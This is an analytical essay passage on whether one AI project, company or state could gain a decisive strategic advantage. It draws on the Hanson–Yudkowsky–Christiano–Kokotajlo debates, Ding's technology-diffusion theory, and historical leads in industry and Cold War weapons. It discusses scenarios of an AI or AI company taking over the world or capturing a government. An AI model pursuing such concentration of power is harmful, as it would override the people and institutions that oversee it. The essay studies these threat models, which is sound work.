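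A third participant pointed out that this would be much harder in an economy transformed by AI. If growth were 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a backer who could fund the leading project one year might be unable to afford it a few years later. Kokotajlo largely accepted this, and agreed that a hoarding project's lead would shrink along with its share of the money. But participants identified two ways around the problem. A company could sell the use of its technology without revealing how it worked, as Google does with its search engine. A government could fund a secret project by taxing the whole economy, so that the project's budget grew as the economy did.

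Christiano's argument is therefore a good reason to expect innovators to sell, but a weaker reason to expect their customers to learn to build the technology themselves. Those customers would still gain from using it, and might become better able to resist the seller.

Yudkowsky agrees that sharing could prevent dominance in some technologies. In these, a project that kept its discoveries to itself would pull ahead of everyone, but if all the projects shared, it would control only a small part of the progress. He thinks AI is different, because a single late discovery could let one project take over the world even after years of sharing. Hanson replied that every big technology can be made to look like a race with one winner, and that he was still waiting for a good argument that AI really is one.

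### Combining against a leader

Hanson warned that announcing a plan to build an AI that takes over the world would look like an act of war to most people who thought it could succeed, however kind the designers said the AI would be, and that these people might attack first. If the AI needed two years to become dominant and others noticed it after one, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but has been done before.

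Christiano's coalition would be looser than a military alliance and much like the existing world economy, in which companies that trade technology with one another advance faster than a company that stays out. Kokotajlo objected that the leader could keep its own secrets and still learn from all the other companies, which could hardly keep theirs from it. Christiano thought the leader would have to pay for other companies' technology as everyone else does, and would need to sell something to afford it.

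Kokotajlo also observed that the second to tenth most powerful countries could usually defeat the most powerful one together but don't normally try. The wars against Napoleon suggest that both of them have a point. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 while France defeated Austria and Russia, then lost to France itself in 1806. As late as 1812, Prussia and Austria supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia. Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria didn't all fight him at once until 1813, and then they won. That coalition took eight years to form, and a leader in AI might need much less time.

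### Firms and states

Most of Christiano's objections are about companies. He makes an exception for major powers, and thinks one could pull ahead and win a war, in less time if progress sped up. A state starts with a much larger share of world output than a company does. The United States produces about a quarter, so it would need to become three times as productive to match all other countries combined. China, with about a sixth, would need to become five times as productive. A state also already has an army, and can fund research through taxes without selling the results. Kokotajlo thought a decisive advantage was significantly more likely if a state was involved, so their views were closer than they had first seemed.

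They still disagree about whether a company could gain control of a state before the state seized its assets. Carl Shulman, a guest in the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the issues would leave such a company in private hands. But nationalization would give the advantage to a state, which Christiano agrees might be able to use it. If the company instead captured the government through the lobbying and activism Kokotajlo has in mind, it would gain the use of an army and a tax system without having to become 10,000 times as productive. This seems a more plausible route for a company than outproducing the world, though officials, courts and soldiers could resist it.

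The other disagreement is about how much of the relevant research one project could do. Christiano argues that a project with more computing power than all the others combined would already account for a large part of world spending, and so would look more like a coalition of states. A smaller project might win if size gave it a huge advantage, but then investors would be making an enormous mistake by not funding bigger ones. Kokotajlo thinks having more computing power than any single rival would be enough.

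Whether rivals would catch up depends partly on what limits progress. Christiano thinks the main limits are computing power, energy and data, not talented people exchanging ideas. He allows that if a few rare individuals were still driving progress once AI dominated the economy, a well-coordinated cartel of them might have a decisive advantage.

### What concentration changes

By 2026 a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, were making the most capable AI models, which weakens the premise that many projects share the work. The largest technology companies also now have budgets of $100 billion a year or more. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company spending $100 billion would need a 150-fold rise in productivity to reach one-eighth of it, the share that Christiano's team reached with a 10,000-fold rise. That is still a huge jump, and several companies of similar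 size are competing to make it.

The factors that Hanson thinks determine a winner's margin have mixed implications for AI. He expects the best competitor to beat the second best by more when there are fewer competitors and when they spend more before the contest is decided. He expects smaller margins when competitors depend on each other, own shares in each other or learn about each other's work. The leading AI companies buy chips from the same few suppliers, share some investors and hire each other's staff, all of which should help the runners-up.

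The companies also sell their technology on a large scale, as Christiano would predict, and use the income to pay for research. But many of them keep their best models' parameters secret, so these sales spread the use of AI more than the ability to build it.

A few rivals might combine against a leader more easily than many could. But if the companies are in the same country, its government could merge them into a national project. The state would then hold the lead, and Christiano's calculation for a billion-dollar team would no longer apply.

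## The case that wide use matters more than being first

Bostrom and Christiano disagree about how soon rivals would catch up with a leader, but both focus mainly on who would have the most capable technology. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks this matters less than how widely a country uses the technology it has. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the winner of each past industrial revolution was the country that used new general-purpose technologies across its whole economy, whether or not it had invented them.

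### Two theories of how countries rise

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which many scholars of international relations use to explain the rise of great powers. In this theory, a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth. It earns monopoly profits while the industries are young, and its wealth gives it power over other countries. Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), a favourable review of Ding's book, describes how his theory differs:

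| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the largest gains come | Soon after the invention | Over the following decades |
| Where the advantage lies | Inventing first and keeping a monopoly | Adopting more widely than rivals |
| Who gains | A few core industries | Most of the economy |
| Whose skills matter most | Brilliant inventors | A large number of engineers |

In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says that one country can hardly corner all the innovations in a technology as basic as electricity or computing. Businesses have to reorganize their work before they gain much from such a technology, and by then several countries have it and some use it much better than others.

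Ding gives electric cars as an example of a leading sector that people mistake for something bigger. China is ahead in them, and they may well transform transport. But AI is changing the electric car industry, for instance by predicting when parts will need maintenance, and advances in electric cars aren't having a similar effect on AI. He therefore doubts that electric cars will do much for China's long-term growth.

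He thinks a country's success in spreading a technology depends on its skill infrastructure, meaning the education systems, training programmes and technical associations that teach large numbers of people the engineering skills the technology requires. These institutions also pass information between the people who improve the technology and the industries that use it. A factory owner who wants to switch to electric motors needs someone who can redesign the plant, but that person doesn't have to be a great inventor.

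### Britain, the United States and Japan

The first of Ding's three historical cases is Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840. The spinning jenny and the water frame, two machines for spinning thread, date from the 1760s, but British productivity and industrial output didn't rise steeply until decades later. Ding concludes that Britain eventually pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands because machinery and the factory system slowly spread through many industries, not because of a few inventions in cotton and iron.

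France had excellent scientists and, from 1794, an elite engineering school, the École Polytechnique. Britain had more practical mechanics, and associations that put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. It also had mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures on technical subjects. Most opened in the 1820s or later, so they may have helped machinery spread further but can't explain how it began to spread.

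In the second case, the United States overtook Britain between 1870 and 1914, and Germany did not match it. Germany had more impressive science and led the world in chemicals, so by leading-sector theory it should have come out ahead. But the United States was better at applying basic chemical processes in many industries. It also widely used machine tools and interchangeable parts, which let a factory assemble guns, sewing machines or bicycles without fitting each piece by hand.

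The United States also had more land, more raw materials and, by 1913, nearly 50% more people than Germany, so it is hard to tell how much of the American lead came from engineering skills. Electricity can't have contributed much to that lead, since its main effect on factory productivity came in the 1920s, after the United States had overtaken Britain.

Japan's challenge to the United States in the late twentieth century is probably the best test, because the theories predict different results. In the 1980s Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics, and many experts expected it to become the leading economy. It didn't, and its productivity growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding finds that Japanese productivity grew about as fast as American productivity in industries that made information technology, but fell far behind in industries that used it heavily. Ding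 thinks the United States did better because it had many more software engineers and computer scientists to help ordinary businesses use computers.

Japan's property and stock markets had also crashed at the start of the 1990s, which hurt its economy for years. The crash may partly explain why computer makers kept up and computer users did not, because it did particular damage to banks, which use computers heavily. A general slump would not by itself explain the difference.

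Ding also tests part of the theory statistically, on a larger group of countries that includes many lesser powers. Countries with broader training in software engineering tended to use computers more widely. This supports his claim that skills help a technology spread, but it isn't evidence that wide use makes a country powerful. Causation could also run the other way, because a country that uses many computers needs programmers.

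The Soviet Union is a harder case for applying the theory to military power. Ding's *Research*, an online summary of his papers, uses the early postwar Soviet Union to argue that a country's ability to spread innovations is a better guide to its long-term growth than its ability to produce them. The Soviet economy was poor at spreading new technology and eventually fell far behind, but for four decades the country was strong enough that the United States could not dictate to it. A state can apparently make up for weak civilian adoption, at great cost, by concentrating its resources on a few weapons.

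### Objections to the theory

In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss the book with Ding. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics, finds Ding's account of the past persuasive but doubts that it helps much with the future. We can see now that electricity was a general-purpose technology, but a government has to decide what to support before anyone knows which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can identify such technologies early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patents mention them. This problem seems less serious for AI, which people already use in many kinds of work.

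Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen complain that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions make for good skill infrastructure. If we call a country's training effective because the technology spread there, the theory can't be proved wrong. Ding admits that the institutions have varied, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but says they share a function. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, although the statistical test is less open to it because it measures training separately from computer use.

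David Kang thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had too few people. He puts its population at about a third of America's, while Ding puts it at about half, which is right for 1990. Ding also points out that Japan's total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s. China's is now around 65%, with more than ten times Japan's population. Japan was therefore a serious challenger, though the 71% partly reflects a very strong yen. Kang still has a point about the long run, because China has about four times as many people as the United States and could match American output by becoming a quarter as productive per person. Ding replies that a large population also uses up resources that the state then can't spend on projecting power.

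Drezner also says the book leaves out politics. New technology harms some people, who may try to stop it. Wei and Solingen give the example of American politicians who have obstructed renewable energy. Ding agrees that this needs more study. He suggests that policies for spreading a technology are hard to pass because they help many people a little, while a policy for a single industry benefits a smaller group.

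Wei and Solingen add that the countries best at spreading technology don't always become the most powerful. Even the winners in Ding's cases fell far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Britain in 1840 and the United States in 1914 had unusually productive economies, but neither could have ruled the other great powers. If AI follows the same pattern, the country that uses it best will be richer and stronger than its rivals without dominating them.

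### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They think people who predict sudden change confuse three processes that run at different speeds: improving AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last is usually the slowest, and a better model does little to speed it up.

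Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a real hospital. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move carefully. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

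*AI as Normal Technology* explicitly excludes military AI, so we can't use it alone to dismiss a military advantage. It is relevant to the claim that the first company or country with a much better model would soon have a much bigger economy. The World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How do new technologies diffuse* also finds that new ways of organizing a business often matter as much as the technology itself.

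More recent figures show that many people have tried AI but few organizations depend on it. *AI's Economic Winners*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a Microsoft estimate that 16.3% of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. If the share kept rising by 1.2 percentage points every six months, it would take about 14 years to reach half the population. New technologies often spread faster once they are familiar, so it will probably take less time.

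The United States, which makes most of the best models, was 24th in Microsoft's ranking, well behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore. So a country can lead in inventing a technology without leading in the share of its people who use it. But the ranking doesn't measure how much people use AI or what they use it for, and neither the Emirates nor Singapore, both small countries, is about to become a great power.

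Companies are also cautious. The European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025:

| Use of AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Infrequent | 33% |
| Moderate | 31% |
| Significant | 7% |

The firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle, as Ding would expect.

Programming is one of the areas where AI has spread fastest. The study *Who is using AI to code?* used a program to detect AI-written functions in code that 160,097 software developers had posted online. According to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, the AI-assisted share of new American code rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% in early 2025, compared with 12% in China. The American lead over other countries is shrinking. AI raised the developers' output by only an estimated 3.6%, and the gains went to experienced programmers. These figures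 are for tools that helped a person write code, but by late 2026 the strongest models could often work alone to complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

AI's effect on productivity in the economy as a whole is less clear. In March 2026, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that American productivity had been growing faster for several years, but that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear. Forecasts differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour. Over ten years that comes to about 20%, or 30 times Acemoglu's figure, though output per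 hour and total factor productivity are different measures.

### AI that can do a whole job

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception to Ding's theory, because AI that replaces workers could drive its own spread. People had to redesign factories to make better use of electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI could itself rewrite a company's software, plan its reorganization and train its staff, or do the staff's work. It would then supply the skills whose shortage has slowed the spread of other technologies.

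In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts AI systems that can join a company much as a new remote employee would, using the same messages, documents and software as everyone else. Companies might spend years struggling to fit weaker AI into their work, then automate many jobs quite suddenly once AI no longer needs special arrangements. New companies could also use AI from the start and take customers from older ones that were slow to change.

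An AI worker would still need permission to see confidential records and spend money, someone would have to take responsibility for its mistakes, and many jobs require physical work. Laws and public opposition could limit the use of AI workers even where they were cheaper and better than people. But these obstacles differ from a shortage of engineers, and a determined government could remove some of them quickly. The slow adoption of earlier AI tools is therefore only weak evidence about how quickly companies would adopt an AI that could replace an employee.

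Such an AI would also change which countries benefit. If AI could do the engineering, a country would gain less from training many engineers and more from having the computing power to run many AIs. That would favour the countries and companies already ahead in AI and weaken Ding's argument that the United States should worry less about keeping its best innovations from China.

Wide use can also make a country dependent on the leader. A country that has built its own power stations can keep them running without the inventor's help, but if its companies rent AI over the internet from a foreign supplier, the supplier or its government could cut them off. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that much of the world starts with American platforms when it adopts AI. The spread of AI to other countries may therefore increase American power over them for as long as they have no good substitute.

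### How armies absorb new technology

Armed forces, too, need time to make good use of inventions. For the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American security experts, many of whom saw adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told them that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military assimilates it. An organization that can't assimilate AI can't benefit from it, however much is available.

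Britain was the first to use tanks in battle, in 1916. In May 1940, Britain and France had more tanks in the field than Germany, and many of theirs had thicker armour. Germany still won, largely because it grouped its tanks in armoured divisions, gave them radios and coordinated them with aircraft, while the French had spread many of theirs among the infantry.

Secrecy can make a new technology harder to put to use. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, before its war with Prussia in 1870, and guarded it so closely that few soldiers had learned to use it when the war began. French crews often fired it from long range, like a cannon, and the Prussian artillery could destroy it from further away. A leader that hides its best technology from rivals may also leave its own army unprepared to use it.

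Some weapons need much less assimilation. In 1945 the United States used atomic bombs with a few modified aircraft and a specially trained unit, without waiting for nuclear power to spread through the economy. It did need a very large industrial base, and the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to change armed forces gradually, as electricity did, and to favour those that can draw on a strong AI industry. But a general-purpose technology could also help someone invent a specific weapon that is useful at once.

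Pruet and colleagues give the example of submarines, which nuclear powers value because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, a century of progress would take place by 2040. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its new missile submarines, but sensor technology would already be 50 years beyond what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's life. A navy could exploit these advances even if hospitals, banks and shops had hardly adopted AI, but it would have to manufacture the sensors, place them across the oceans and learn to act on what they detected.

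Pruet and colleagues also discuss "spiky" AI, which would be extraordinarily good in a few areas and ordinary in others, and name cybersecurity as an area of rapid improvement. Since a cyberattack needs no new factories, AI's slow spread through a country's economy would do little to delay one. To win a war this way, the country would still have to find weaknesses in the systems its enemy most depended on, and exploit the disruption before the enemy repaired those systems.

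## How long technological leads have lasted

The value of a lead depends on how long rivals take to catch up. Historical estimates range from less than a month to more than a century, mostly because researchers timed different things. A company that knows how its competitor's machine works may still be years from building one, and a country that has just imported its first tractors hasn't caught up with the country that invented them.

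### Companies

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms and found that within 12 to 18 months of a firm deciding to develop a new product or process, its rivals generally knew about the decision. Details of how the product or process worked usually leaked out within about a year.

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, describes a study he did with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, a firm that legally imitated one of these products spent 65% as much as the innovator and took 70% as long, counting from the start of its own research to the day its version went on sale. Imitators copied about 60% of the patented products within four years.

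The length of the lead also depends on when the imitator starts. Suppose a product takes five years to develop. A rival that waits until the product is on sale, then takes 70% as long, will be three and a half years behind. A rival that hears about the project 12 to 18 months after the decision to develop it, and starts work then, will be only that far behind, even if it has to do everything itself.

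*Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports a survey of 650 research managers in 130 lines of business. The survey asked how long a firm would typically need to duplicate a competitor's innovation and have a significant impact on the market. The table shows how many of 129 industries had a median answer in each range.

| Type of new product | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | More than 3 years | Not possible in time |
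|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 10 | 3 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 13 | 2 |
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 48 | 9 |

Managers usually estimated that copying a major new product would take one to three years, and often longer if it was patented. In 93 of 127 industries, they thought copying a major patented product would cost more than three-quarters as much as the original research.

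The managers also rated ways of protecting an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). A head start scored 5.4 for products and 5.1 for manufacturing processes. Patents scored 4.3 for products and 3.5 for processes, largely because competitors could legally invent around them, although drug companies rated product patents at 6.5. Secrecy scored 3.6 for products and 4.3 for processes, since a company has to show customers its product but can hide its factory. These ratings are opinions, and the survey left out firms without publicly traded shares, which would include most start-ups. The ratings suggest that a lead of a year or two can be valuable in business, because the leader uses the time to cut its costs and win customers.

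Competitors entered new markets much sooner in the late twentieth century than at its start. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-mover advantage and the speed of competitive entry, 1887-1986*, measured the time between the first sale and the start of competitors' entry for 46 major new products in the United States. It fell from almost 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They think the main reason is that knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms, though growing markets also helped.

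A market leader can keep its advantage after other firms enter. Lieberman and Montgomery's *First-mover/pioneer strategies* reviews several studies of what happens after entry. In one large set of business data, pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Money market funds are easy to imitate, yet the first fund of a given kind had an average market share of 29%, compared with 19% for the second and 6% for the third.

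Other evidence is less favorable to pioneers. In a study of 36 product categories, 47% of pioneers failed, compared with 8% of the companies that became early market leaders. Some records leave out pioneers that failed before anyone else succeeded, which makes going first look safer than it was.

A company can stay on top for a long time through a series of short leads. Samsung was first with several generations of memory chips in a row, and paid for each new generation with the high profits it made early in the previous one. Digital Equipment Corporation was just as successful with minicomputers, until competitors took its market with personal computers, without having to match its minicomputers.

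### Countries

Economists who study whole countries report much longer delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Comin and Mestieri found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. The most recent estimate, from *How do new technologies diffuse*, is 41 years for 31 technologies.

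These delays are partly inferred, because good records of a technology's first use are rare. Comin and Mestieri start from each country's yearly use of the technology, such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of its economy. When they plot these figures, the curves have much the same shape everywhere. A curve further to the right means the technology arrived later, and a lower curve means the country used it less intensively.

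The method is rough. In *How do new technologies diffuse*, only 57% of country-technology pairs gave results that were both plausible and precise, and even some of these imply that a country adopted a technology several years before it was invented.

The delays also varied widely. The shortest tenth were 7 years or less, and the longest tenth were 81 years or more. The mean delay was 119 years for steam and motor ships, 51 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks.

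Technologies reach most countries sooner than they used to, but the newest figures exaggerate the change. 4G began commercial service in 2009 and the data stop in 2023, so the average can't yet include a country that will wait 20 years for it. 4G could also use many of the masts built for earlier mobile networks.

Another problem is that the delay is measured from invention, which may be long before the technology is useful. Electric cars have an average delay of 37 years because the count starts from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Hardly anyone in any country bought an electric car for decades afterwards. For most of the 37 years, electric cars were waiting on better batteries and lower prices, and nobody had much of a lead.

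Comparing when countries reached the same level of use avoids this problem. Vietnam, for example, had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980, so it was 14 years behind.

*How do new technologies diffuse* finds that developing countries, once they have a technology, use it about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, on average. For technologies invented before 1990, the paper confirms Comin and Mestieri's finding that this gap has widened. It finds the opposite for mobile networks, and puts the intensity of 4G use in developing countries at 135% of the level in advanced ones. But the 4G data count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have a phone, so they are poor evidence that the gap in use has closed.

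Countries that lag in a technology slowly catch up. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito studied about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year (*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, 2006). At that rate, a gap halves in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

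They also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next. This suggests that most countries lag for lasting reasons, such as poverty or a lack of trained people, rather than because somebody is keeping a particular secret from them.

### Cold War weapons

Bostrom based his estimate of one month to five years on dates like those below. Each is the date of the first successful test or flight, except for multiple warheads (several warheads on one missile, each with its own target), where it is the date of deployment.

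| Technology | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 16 July 1945 | Soviet Union, 29 August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1 November 1952 | Soviet Union, 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, 21 August 1957 | United States, 28 November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, 4 October 1957 | United States, 31 January 1958 | 4 months |
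| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 12 April 1961 | United States, 5 May 1961 | 23 days |
| Multiple warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

Each superpower was first three times, so being ahead in one of these technologies was no guarantee of being ahead in the next.

Some of the gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of August 1953 contained layers of fusion fuel, but most of its energy came from fission. The United States had tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful kind, in 1952, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until 22 November 1955. By that standard the gap was three years instead of nine months. But the American device of 1952 weighed more than 70 tons and no aircraft could have carried it, so it wasn't a usable weapon.

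The 23-day gap between the first Soviet and American human spaceflights also understates the lead. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth, while Alan Shepard made a 15-minute suborbital flight. An American first reached orbit in February 1962, ten months after Gagarin.

The first country to develop a technology may be slower to produce it in quantity. The Soviet Union flew the first intercontinental missile but deployed only a handful of that model, which needed a huge launch site and took hours to prepare. By the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union.

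Most of these gaps are too short for the second country to have waited for the first to succeed before copying it. Both superpowers announced in 1955 that they planned to launch satellites, and they were building them at the same time. The fission bomb is closer to a case of copying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and based its first bomb on an American design, but it still needed four years.

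### Closest rivals and average countries

It would make no sense to combine all these figures into one typical lead, as the fission bomb shows. The Soviet Union had it after 4 years, Britain after 7, France after 15 and China after 19. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, 81 years after the first test. More than 180 others have none, mostly because they never tried to build them or gave up. The average delay across all these countries would have been useless to a country hoping to dominate the world in 1945, because the Soviet Union was the rival that mattered.

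The 41-year average for civilian technologies has the same problem, because it includes many poor countries that were never competing with the inventor. Advanced economies typically adopted a new technology 20 to 80 years before the global average, according to *How do new technologies diffuse*. The average therefore doesn't show that a leader would have decades before its strongest competitor caught up. The long delays are still relevant to how unequal the world might become, or how many countries would depend on a leader for their supplies.

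A lead can continue after a rival's first success. The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, but in 1950 it had about 5 bombs and the United States had about 300. Agarwal and Gort's figure of 3.4 years also doesn't show when a lead ended, since a competitor can enter a market with a much worse product. The date of the rival's first success is the right measure if the leader needs a monopoly, but the lead may last years longer if the leader only needs to be much stronger.

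The imitation studies and the Cold War dates are the best comparison for a contest between major powers or large companies. They suggest that a determined and capable rival usually produces its own version within about five years, and often within two. But the Cold War table leaves out technologies that nobody else has matched, which makes leads look shorter than they were.

### Leads that lasted for decades

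The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so in the 57 years since. The basic principles were never secret. The Soviet Union tried, but its Moon rocket failed on all four test flights, and after losing the race it had little reason to keep paying for the program. The United States stopped going in 1972. A lead can last a long time if rivals don't think catching up is worth the money, but such a lead is unlikely to threaten them.

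Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, were a much greater threat to rivals. The American F-117 entered service in 1983, and no other country had a stealth combat aircraft in service until China introduced the J-20 in 2017, 34 years later. The theory was available to everyone. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published equations in 1962 that American engineers later used to design the F-117. Other countries lacked the computing power, materials and manufacturing precision to turn the theory into an aircraft, and the money to develop them. The Soviet Union also collapsed eight years into the American lead.

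Rivals found ways to fight stealth aircraft without building their own. In 1999 Yugoslav forces shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile type from the early 1960s. The United States still won that war, so the single loss did little to cancel its advantage. But a rival may need much less time to find a countermeasure than to match the technology.

The Dutch company ASML probably has the longest lead in an important part of today's computer industry. It makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres to print the finest details on computer chips. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in mass production around 2019. In 2026, ASML was still the only company selling these machines.

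ASML is protected partly because its machine is extremely difficult to build. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second to produce the light. Air and glass absorb this light, so the whole process takes place in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and ASML owns 24.9% of the Zeiss business that supplies them. A competitor would also have to find or create equally good suppliers for thousands of other parts.

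ASML also has very few possible customers, and they have helped it stay ahead. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in the company and contributed to its research. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon had worked on the same technology, but gave up before they had a machine ready for mass production. A new competitor would have to spend billions and then persuade a handful of chipmakers to risk using an unproven machine in their factories.

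Levin and colleagues found something similar in the 1980s. Guided missiles and several kinds of industrial machinery were very expensive to duplicate, even though patents gave them little protection. The researchers think the products were so complex that taking one apart was a costly way to learn how to make it.

Depending on other companies can also hurt a pioneer. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of earlier generations of lithography machines. It found that firms that entered a new generation early did badly if other companies hadn't yet solved the problems with the masks and light-sensitive coatings the machines needed. A rival starting today would find most of those problems solved.

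ASML's monopoly has made it rich, with a profit of €9.6 billion in 2025, but it hasn't given the company power over governments, which use export controls to limit the countries it may sell to. ASML may also face a Chinese rival. News reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype that produced extreme-ultraviolet light but hadn't yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers reportedly helped build it.

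### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Complex technologies are hard to copy partly because their makers know more than they can write down. Philosophers and sociologists call this tacit knowledge. It includes a feel for when a process is going wrong and the small habits that an experienced team follows without thinking of them as part of the method.

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. The design was public and the scientists were experts, but Collins found that nobody succeeded with written instructions alone. Every team that got a laser to work had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one.

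An organization can even lose its own tacit knowledge. The United States made a secret material for its nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product came out wrong. They eventually discovered that an impurity in the original ingredients had been essential, and that the modern process was removing it. The original team had never known the impurity mattered. A rival working from stolen blueprints may have even more trouble reproducing a technology than its inventor does.

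This kind of barrier slows competitors down, but it can disappear when skilled people move. European potters had Chinese porcelain to examine for centuries before researchers in Saxony worked out how to make it, in about 1708. Japan had started making porcelain a hundred years earlier, with the help of Korean potters whom its invading armies had brought back. The ruler of Saxony kept the method's main discoverer as a virtual prisoner to protect the secret, but within about ten years a factory in Vienna had lured away workers who knew the method and was making porcelain too.

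Modern companies also learn from each other's staff, though how much depends on the industry. Managers surveyed by Levin and colleagues gave hiring a competitor's researchers an average score of about 4 on a seven-point scale as a way to learn about its technology. The score was below about 3 in a fifth of industries and 5 or more in another fifth. The managers rated doing their own research highest, for both products and processes. A follower apparently has to rediscover a good deal itself, even when it knows what the leader has achieved.

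Tacit knowledge may protect a lead in AI less well than it protects a lead in machinery. Someone who stole a leading model wouldn't learn from it how to train one, but could still run it. And if AI systems come to do most of the research, much of the skill that now exists only in people's heads would be in files that someone could copy. A rival could then gain far more from a single theft than from hiring a few of the leader's employees.

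## Whether faster progress lengthens or shortens a lead

Strong rivals have usually caught up within a few years, but a few years might matter much more if research were faster. If AI made technology advance ten times as quickly, a country three years behind would be behind by 30 years of ordinary progress. Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument for AI Impacts in 2019 and later found a mistake in it.

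### Thirty years of progress in three years or less

Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Paul Christiano's forecast that the AI transition would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. People often cite this forecast as a reason to think that many projects will advance together and none will get far ahead. Kokotajlo still put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

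Kokotajlo first asked how many years' lead would have been decisive in the industrial age. He used chess ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once iron-hulled steamships appeared, and fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until they ran out of ammunition. He concluded that several states in the past 300 years could have conquered the world as it was 30 years earlier. They couldn't conquer the world of their own time because other great powers were about as advanced.

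If progress were 10 times faster, a lead of 3 years would contain as much progress as those 30 years. If it were 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, so one project might well have such a lead.

The 30-year figure is a guess, and readers of the essay disputed it. One said that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel because the economy of 1910 couldn't have supplied them. Kokotajlo thought Germany would conquer western Europe before that happened, or reorganize its industry within a year or two. Another reader pointed out that Kokotajlo had based the figure on the largest countries, whereas an AI project might have a hundred-thousandth of the world's income. Kokotajlo agreed that a smaller group would need a longer lead. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world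 of 1970.

### Ideas kept and ideas shared

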